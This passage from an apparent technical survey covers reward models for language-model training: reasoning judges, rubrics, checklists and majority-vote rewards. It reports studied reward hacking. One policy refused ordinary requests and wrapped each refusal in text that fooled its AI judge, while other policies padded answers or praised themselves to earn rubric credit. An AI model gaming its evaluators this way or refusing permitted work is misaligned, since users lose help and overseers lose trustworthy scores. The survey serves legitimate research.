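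BTPO can't average over every possible assessment, so it samples four for each response. Suppose the assessments of the preferred response lead to "yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and those of the rejected response with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.6 and 0.3, which gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.6/0.9, or 67%. BTPO multiplies the update by the remaining 33%, as the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss does. The update favours assessments that gave the preferred response a high chance of "yes" and discourages those that did the same for the rejected one.

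The table shows accuracy for judges based on Llama 3.1 8B. A random guesser would score 50%.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| Pairwise judge, right-or-wrong reward | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Pointwise judge, right-or-wrong reward | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| BTPO | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

BTPO beat the scalar model on all three tests with each of four base models, by 1.3 to 9.1 percentage points. Without the weighting, its accuracy on mathematics with Llama 3.2 3B fell from 81.6% to 62.1%. Giving a scalar model written assessments to read changed its accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

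The two other judges were at a disadvantage because they saw no example judgements before reinforcement learning, and small models often make formatting errors. But the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had learned from such examples, also scored close to chance on instruction following and mathematics. These scores are hard to reconcile with its strong results on other benchmarks, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend a good deal on the test. Reasoning does not reliably beat a scalar model on the same data, and the method with the most consistent gains still uses the Bradley-Terry model.

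### Correct verdicts with unsound critiques

A judge that has only two options can be right by luck. If it has a sound reason for its verdict on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts alone also rewards those guesses and the arguments it wrote for them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examined how often judges reached correct verdicts with flawed critiques. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing, and counted a judge's critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On mathematics problems, correct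 answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

In one example, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and picks the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors. The judge chose the right answer here, but the same reasoning could lead it to choose a well-organised answer full of mistakes.

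These percentages are estimates, because a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the critiques with the human ones, and a critique can count as flawed for making a valid point the annotator didn't mention. On 49 cases that the researchers checked by hand, this kind of comparison was right 92% of the time. Without the human critique to compare against, Gemini was right only 73% of the time, so a model can't easily replace human critiques as a check on a judge's reasoning.

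Wang and colleagues therefore give the judge an extra reward when its verdict is correct and its critique makes the same main points as the human one. Judges trained this way did better on HelpSteer3 than judges trained on verdicts alone. To reduce annotation, the researchers trained another model to predict the extra reward for examples without human critiques. But this method still requires some annotators to write their reasons, which is more work than marking the better response.

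### What the benchmarks measure

Most of these results are accuracies on reward-model benchmarks, whose labels don't always record what people prefer:

- RewardBench 2 tests factuality, instruction following, mathematics and safety, among other things. Its labels rest mostly on automatic checks and AI judges.
- RM-Bench pairs a good response with one that has a subtle error, and varies the style of both. A plain correct answer may have to compete with a wrong one that is longer and better formatted.
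- JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions, so its labels depend on correctness alone.

Unlike PPE Preference, none of the three benchmarks mainly measures agreement with human votes. A judge that is good at finding errors can therefore get the top score on them even if a scalar model is better at predicting which answer people will choose.

The newer *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge long research reports. It has 331 groups of two to four reports on the same question, with lengths within 10% of each other so that a preference for long answers wouldn't help. The best language model used as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 78.9%, and the best scalar reward model scored 63.8%. Judges did better when they compared reports than when they scored each one separately.

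Writing out a judgement may not have caused the gap, because most of the judges were also far larger than the scalar models and were trained differently. Prometheus, a small judge with 7 billion parameters, scored only 36.4%. The labels also came from AI judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that followed detailed rubrics, although human experts removed the cases where they completely disagreed.

### Policies trained against reasoning judges

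A benchmark gives a judge a fixed set of responses, whereas a policy in training keeps shifting towards responses that the judge scores highly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge's accuracy on benchmarks predicts its success in training. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments on overoptimisation, a large model replaced people as the gold standard, in this case OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on these scores, some with written reasoning and some without, and then trained policies against each judge.

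| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

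Agreement, measured as Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance) multiplied by 100, did not predict which judges would work in training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet it trained policies that the gold judge rated highly. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but its policies learned to exploit it. Larger judges without reasoning delayed this reward hacking but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

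Judges that wrote about 980 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning per judgement led to better policies than those that wrote 200, and judges that wrote only 43 led to the most severe hacking.

The seemingly successful policies had misleading gold scores, which rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B policy. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request and surrounded the refusal with text that led the judge to rate it as appropriate. The gold judge gave these useless answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

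The same policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1. A different model, GPT-4.1, judges that benchmark by comparing responses in pairs. A policy can therefore do well on a benchmark by manipulating its AI judge, even if that judge had no part in the training.

In this experiment, reasoning made the small judges agree more with the gold judge, even where the gold judge missed faults. People would have noticed the refusals at once if they had provided the gold scores, but nobody has run that experiment at this scale. The results also don't settle whether reasoning makes a judge harder to fool. In mathematics, as the previous section described, checkers that wrote out their reasoning were easier to trick than those that gave only a verdict.

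### Order bias and cost

DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the responses before each judgement, so that bias towards a particular position in the prompt tends to cancel out in the vote. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead has the judge compare each pair in both orders, and drops the pair if the verdicts disagree. This removes pairs where the judge picks the first response both times, but a judge that guesses at random each time will still agree with itself on about half the pairs, and those are kept.

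They use the surviving verdicts directly as rewards for a policy, without fitting any scores. A response earns a positive reward if it beats its partner and a negative one if it loses, and winners longer than the shortest winner earn less. Policies trained this way played fictional characters better than those trained on scalar rewards with PPO or GRPO. Part of that gain may come from the adjustment for length or from a further reward for varied answers.

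Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation for a reasoning judge too. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one. Cao and colleagues avoid this by comparing each response with only one other. Eight responses form four pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes eight judgements. But a good response earns a negative reward if the one response it is compared with is better.

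Even pointwise reasoning takes far more compute than producing a scalar score. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained each policy for about 120 hours, using 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for its reasoning judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues name the compute required as an obstacle to using DeepSeek-GRM in large-scale reinforcement learning, and voting multiplies that compute by the number of judgements.

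### The judge in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek has since adopted such a judge for a major model. R1's training still included a scalar reward model fitted to preference pairs, but according to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company no longer used conventional scalar reward models in post-training. Rules and test cases still provided the rewards for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek assembled training data with rubrics and used a generative reward model to assess the policy's responses.

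The policy itself acts as this judge. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to answer prompts and to evaluate answers, so improvements in its reasoning can help with both. This could reduce the overoptimisation seen with fixed judges. But a model that has learned something false may repeat it in an answer and then rate that answer as correct. Training the judge can correct this only if the correct verdict comes from outside the model.

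Some of those verdicts presumably come from people. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the method performs better with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Its one-paragraph description doesn't state how many annotations were used or whether they were comparisons, ratings or something else. It also calls the scoring highly robust without reporting a test against a scalar reward model. DeepSeek has dropped the scalar model and greatly reduced its use of human annotation, but it may still use human comparisons.

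The rubrics are another possible source of human input. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that the criteria for a generative reward model can come from people, another model or the reward model itself. DeepSeek does not specify who or what wrote the rubrics for V4.

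## Rubrics and written principles instead of comparisons

A preference pair records which response an annotator chose, but not why. With rubrics and written principles, someone first writes down what makes a response good, and a language model then grades responses against that standard. DeepSeek-V4's training used rubrics this way for tasks that are hard to check. This approach can remove human annotators from the grading, but comparisons are often still used elsewhere, for example to write the criteria.

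### From principles to safety policies

The best-known forerunner is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful content. The developers wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. The model criticised and revised its answers to harmful requests using these principles, and the developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. An AI annotator then supplied the comparisons, as described earlier, and the developers trained a preference model on them.

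Preference pairs therefore remained, but a model judged which response was less harmful, while people still judged which was more helpful. The main gain was flexibility, because Anthropic could change what counted as harmful by editing a principle and generating new comparisons instead of paying for new annotations.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from the kind of instructions developers write for safety annotators. In one simplified example, when the model should refuse a request, a short apology with a statement that it can't comply scores 7 points. Each fault, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by a point, and a response with disallowed content scores 1. A language model checks simple statements about each response, such as whether it contains an apology, and a small fitted model combines the results into a safety reward.

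OpenAI fitted that combination to rankings of synthetic responses, so the method still used comparisons, although no annotator made them. It then added the safety reward to the score of an ordinary helpfulness reward model trained on human preferences.

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for the o-series reasoning models, trains a model to follow a written safety policy without using preference pairs. A model with the relevant policy in its prompt writes example answers, including its reasoning about the policy, and a judge model that also has the policy discards the poor ones. The developers then fine-tune the model on the remaining answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores each response individually against the policy. OpenAI has not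 published enough about the o-series to show whether other parts of its training used preference pairs.

### Grading a response criterion by criterion

These methods apply one set of principles or policies to many prompts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead give each prompt its own rubric. A strong language model reads the prompt and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

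reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a user who takes blood-pressure tablets asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache. The table shows a short rubric for this prompt, using the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave each category.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
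| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | Important | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Asks which tablets the user takes | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids advising the user to stop the tablets | Pitfall | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

Both responses earn 2.5 of the 3.5 available points, a reward of 0.71. B leaves out the one essential warning but makes up for it by meeting two less important criteria. A weighted sum allows this whenever the less important criteria together weigh at least as much as the essential one.

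The policy trains on these rewards with GRPO, in groups of 16 responses. A rule-based reward is a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics can also supplement fixed rules. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

The weights show how much each quality matters within a prompt, which is some of the cardinal information that preference pairs lack. But the formula gives every prompt a maximum reward of 1, so a rubric about spelling counts as much as one about dangerous medical advice. The trade-offs between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum described therefore remain unsolved.

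### What the gains were measured against

In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench resembles the training, because a judge grades medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, so it is more independent of the training.

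The baseline in both cases was a language model that gave each response one overall rating, not a Bradley-Terry reward model. The results therefore show that written criteria can help a judge, but they don't show that written criteria work better than preference data.

The first version of the paper, which reported gains of 28% and 13%, gives more detail. The table shows the scores of policies that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics.

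| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Overall rating, guided by the rubric | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The rubric worked better when the judge saw the whole list and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 than when the reward was a weighted sum. A single rating lets the judge decide how to balance the criteria but makes the reward harder to inspect. Even so, it did only about as well as giving the judge the reference answer from which GPT-4o had written the rubric. Much of the gain may therefore come from the information in the reference answer rather than from dividing it into criteria.

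### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested written criteria against reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. Small models wrote responses of varying quality to each instruction, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways a response could fail. It then turned these into yes-or-no questions, each with an importance score from 0 to 100.

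The Qwen model scored each response 25 times on every question, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could answer a question, such as whether a text contains three commas, they included the program's result in the average.

The researchers then converted the grades into preference pairs. The policy generated two responses to each instruction, and the one with the higher weighted score was labeled as preferred. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion and trained the policy on them with DPO. The method still used pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss, but the preferences came from checklists instead of annotators.

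This is a clean test because a reward model can label the same kind of pairs. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Source of the labels | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
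| AI judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| AI judge with checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists did best on FollowBench and InFoBench, which test whether a response meets detailed requirements, and were the only source of labels that improved every benchmark. But the paper's title overstates the results. The Skywork model, a scalar reward model trained on comparisons, did better on the two benchmarks of general conversation, narrowly on Arena-Hard and by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Checklists seem most useful when the user's instructions already contain most of what matters.

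The last two rows use the same model as the judge, so the checklists account for the 5-point difference on FollowBench. But the checklists didn't make the model especially accurate at judging pairs. It chose the better response on 80.7% of RewardBench's hard chat questions, compared with 89.9% for Skywork, and on 71.4% of the safety questions, compared with 93.0%. As with the reasoning judges in the previous section, benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to how well a judge trains a policy.

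Checklists are also expensive to apply. Grading all the pairs took about four days on eight GPUs, while the DPO training took three hours.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write good rubrics, but each new prompt needs its own. The expert rubrics for science and mathematics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) averaged 18 criteria per prompt. To avoid this work, most developers have a language model write the rubrics.

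Judging with a model-written rubric can be less accurate than judging without one. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to write rubrics from the prompt alone, then use them to judge pairs of responses. Its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without rubrics to 42.9% with them. When GPT-4o read eight sample responses before writing the rubrics, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

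Shen and colleagues improved the rubrics further by splitting any criterion that more than two of the eight samples met, since a criterion that most responses meet does little to distinguish them. They also removed duplicates and gave less weight to criteria that tended to give the same results. Accuracy reached 73.3%. Half of the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, so GPT-4o may also have taken some correct answers from them.

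One of their filters discards any criterion that favours a response from the small model Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o. This filter needs no annotator, but it still uses preference pairs, in which the stronger model's response is assumed to be better.

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) studies judges that write their own rubrics. It first trains two 8-billion-parameter models as reasoning judges on 5,000 preference pairs. The table shows average accuracy over four reward-model benchmarks.

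| Judge | Based on Tulu3-8B | Based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Own rubric | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| Rubric from a 32-billion-parameter model | 70.4 | 78.4 |

Self-written rubrics made the weaker judge worse and the stronger one slightly better. To find out why, Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 rate the rubrics. On 300 difficult pairs, highly rated rubrics raised the Tulu3 judge's accuracy from 50.3% to 58.5%, and low-rated ones lowered it to 39.6%. But GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, so highly rated rubrics were by definition more likely to favor the right answer.

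Their remedy, C2, uses preference pairs to identify helpful rubrics. For each pair, the model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how far each one moves the model's verdict towards the correct label. The most helpful and the most misleading rubric then form a new pair. DPO trains the rubric writer on these new pairs, and GRPO trains the judge both to pick the right response and to recognise misleading rubrics. If the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, C2 judges without a rubric. The method needs no human-written criteria, but it depends entirely on preference labels.

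*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses human comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics, because experts can compare two reports more easily than they can write a rubric. Sixteen experts, at least three for each pair, compared reports on more than 5,000 research questions. The model received a reward of 1 if its rubric gave the preferred report a higher score and −1 otherwise. The reward also included a language model's rating of the rubric's quality and a penalty of 1 for an invalid format. Once trained, the model writes rubrics for questions that no expert has seen. The method still relies on human comparisons, but it uses them to train the model to choose which standards to apply, not to produce a score directly.

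### Finding new criteria during training

A fixed rubric can't cover everything a policy will learn to do. Rezaei and colleagues cite policies that learned to praise their own answers with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the judge to rate the advice as relevant. Their method, OnlineRubrics, therefore adds criteria during training.

At each step, the method takes eight pairs of responses to a prompt. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from an earlier version of it. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover, turns the useful ones into weighted criteria, and merges duplicates. The judge then grades the policy's responses against both the original and the new criteria.

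Suppose a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. Two responses mention this and get full marks, but one also says the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Comparing them reveals this difference, so the method can add a criterion for it.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that if true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in the expected policy update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria the rubric omits. Adding one of them lowers the limit, though adding a mistaken criterion could introduce new errors.

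OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% over training on the original human-written rubrics alone. The language model compares responses only to discover what the criteria should be. It doesn't have to name a winner, and no annotator compares responses.

### Why judges go back to comparing responses

Comparison can also return in the grading. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models that search the web and write research reports. At first, a judge gave each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. About half of the total scores were close to the maximum, so good and poor reports looked alike, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. The researchers suspect that a judge tends to be generous when it has nothing to compare a report with.

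The judge next compared each report with a reference report by a stronger model and recorded a win, tie or loss. The policy lost nearly every time at first, so almost all the rewards were zero.

Their final design combines the two approaches. The judge reads both reports together and gives each one a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted marks give each report a total J between 0 and 1, and

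score = J(report) / (J(report) + J(reference))

If the policy's report gets 0.72 and the reference 0.80, the score is 0.47. The researchers then convert scores into five reward levels, from 0 for scores below 0.425 to 1 for scores of 0.5 or more. This report earns 0.5, and a slightly better one with a total of 0.76 would earn 0.75, so the policy can gain from small improvements long before it beats the reference.

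This has the same form as Bradley and Terry's original formula, p_A / (p_A + p_B), with the judge's totals as the strengths. But these strengths aren't fitted to recorded choices, and the result is a reward rather than the probability of a preference. The researchers also tried DPO on pairs of reports ranked by rubric score, but training was unstable and the reports did not improve.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, object more generally to adding up separate scores, because this requires a judge to use the same scale across different prompts and criteria. Their judge identifies how two responses differ, then writes criteria for that pair. It scores the first response against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average of these scores.

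To save computation, the system compares every response in a group with one randomly chosen member, so a group of 16 needs 15 comparisons instead of 120. The judge follows a written guideline for choosing criteria, which the researchers improved by keeping edits that raised agreement with about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. Human preferences therefore shape the guideline, but the judge needs no training.

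*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) argues instead that criteria drawn from comparing responses can miss a requirement that all of them meet or all of them violate. Liu and Wang's system, ReVeR, writes its rubric from the instruction alone and scores each response separately. The same approach failed with GPT-4o, but ReVeR's rubric writer had learned from the reasoning of a stronger model. With 4 billion parameters, ReVeR had higher average accuracy than 8-billion-parameter rubric judges that compare pairs, most clearly on instruction following.

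ReVeR's training still used preference labels. The stronger model wrote rubrics and judged responses without seeing the labels, and Liu and Wang then discarded every example in which its scores disagreed with the labels, keeping 30,310 of 41,388. Grading therefore doesn't require comparing responses, but Liu and Wang relied on preference pairs to choose which rubrics and verdicts to train on.

### Judges that credit unmet criteria

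A rubric is still an imperfect reward, so a policy can exploit it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes. The judge may credit a response for criteria it doesn't meet, and the rubric may omit something important.

To study the first, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models served as a reference panel. At regular checkpoints, the researchers measured what share of the weight of the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit was rejected by all three panel members.

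| Training judge | Rejected share, medicine | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the policy was mostly learning to earn credit for criteria it had not met. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward from its training judge kept rising. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score improved until the end.

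The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size: accepting a response that met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug when the criterion also asked for the dose; crediting something the response only implied; and accepting a related topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that a better judge reduces a general weakness of rubric grading without removing it.

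Running a panel of three frontier models during training is expensive, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

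### Rubrics that omit what matters

The second cause remains even if the judge makes no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from the original model and from the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same models preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

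The trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The structure of the rubrics plausibly explains this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or confirm that something is absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the second kind fell slightly. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics.

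Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing the pitfall criteria did not lower the policy's HealthBench score, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a language model struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make. An annotator comparing two whole answers doesn't need such a list, and can mark down an error or a tedious digression that nobody anticipated. Rubrics lose this advantage of pairwise comparisons, though it depends on the annotator noticing the fault.

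### Stronger judges, tools and revised rubrics

A stronger judge helps with both problems. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on only 37.6% of prompts when judging without the rubric.

Tools can check some criteria more reliably than a judge can by reading the response. ReVeR's judge can write and run a program to count words or look for a forbidden term. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to questions about images. A language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a fixed rule checks it against the right answer. The model isn't given the right answer, so it can't copy it by mistake. These checks reduced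 the number of failed responses that received credit.

Both systems also prevent the trade-off in the ibuprofen example. ReVeR ranks responses first by how many mandatory requirements they meet, and uses other qualities only to break ties. Yu and colleagues give a reward of zero to any response that fails an essential criterion. If the warning about blood pressure is mandatory, response A scores higher than B.

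OnlineRubrics can address omissions in a rubric by adding a criterion against a fault once the fault appears. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for a policy to succeed with one template that suits the whole list, but it doesn't add missing criteria.

Another option is to remove the judge from training. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) make two copies of a model and show the rubric to only one. The copy without the rubric writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards those of the other copy. This works because models do much better with the rubric in the prompt. With it, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on medical questions rose from 33% to 78%.

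Across four models, the method raised medical scores by an average of 6.1 percentage points and science scores by 4.9, while GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. The method also avoided about a million calls to the judge in medical training alone. With a stronger judge, GRPO outperformed it in some settings. Because the copy that guides training is given the same rubric, the method could still train a policy to neglect what the rubric omits. The main tests could miss this because they also graded responses against rubrics.

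## Rewards drawn from the model's own answers

Rubric methods still take information from outside the policy, such as a reference answer, preference labels or a stronger judge. Some researchers remove these too and compute the reward from the policy's own output. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call such a reward intrinsic. An external reward also needs no human labels, but it comes from outside the model, for example from a program that runs code or a collection of text.

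### Voting on the answer

The simplest intrinsic reward replaces the answer key with a vote. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, the policy answers a question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label:

reward = 1 if the response's final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise

GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of the responses. The policy trains on the same questions it is later tested on, but without the correct answers. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

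| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training can make the policy more accurate than its original majority vote. On one set of contest problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points higher than that vote's accuracy. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the votes getting better as the policy improves. The gains shrank as problems got harder, from 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels to 17 on the hardest.

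### When the majority is right and when it is wrong

Suppose a policy answers a question with 42 half the time, with 36 three times in ten, and with assorted other numbers otherwise. Given enough samples, 42 wins the vote. He and colleagues show that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β then gives the majority answer with probability

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where p is its current probability. With β at 1, each full round of training multiplies the odds of 42 by 2.7, and the other answers shrink in proportion.

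| Rounds of training | Accuracy if the right answer is 42 | Accuracy if the right answer is 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% |

The samples, votes and rewards are the same in both columns, so the training run can't be used to tell which column applies. Real training takes smaller steps than this, but He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every step makes it more likely, the policy ends up always giving it.

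Drawing more samples doesn't help if the policy's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this error from a small sample missing that answer. On a question with two possible answers, if each response is right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 responses is right 79% of the time, and the majority of 63 about 95%. If each response is right 40% of the time, those figures are 21% and 5%.

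Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so their method deals only with the sampling error. It updates more cautiously on questions where the vote is split, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests. It also turns each vote into preference pairs, with majority answers as winners, and trains on them with a variant of DPO. A method can therefore still use pairwise comparisons and the logistic formula when nobody outside the model supplies a label.

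Zuo and colleagues offer a reason why voting also works on hard questions. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The policy's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the vote was wrong, most of them differed from the voted answer and correctly received a reward of 0.

That 92% is limited reassurance, because a policy can learn in the wrong direction even when most of its rewards are correct. Suppose that, of 64 responses, 10 give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one, and 50 give other wrong answers. Then 78% of the rewards are correct, but every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and every right answer gets 0. The formula for checker errors (J = 1 − a − b) gives a J of about −0.17, so the policy learns in the wrong direction on this question. Once right answers stop appearing among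 the samples, training can no longer reinforce them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for treating bad labels as a fixed property of a question, when the damage builds up during training.

### Rewarding confidence

A vote needs answers that a program can match. Confidence can be measured for any text. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which puts a measure called self-certainty into GRPO in place of a correctness reward:

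self-certainty = average over the response's tokens of KL(U, π)

Here π is the policy's probability distribution for the next token and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61. The reward therefore rises as the policy's probabilities become less even, whether or not the resulting text is true.

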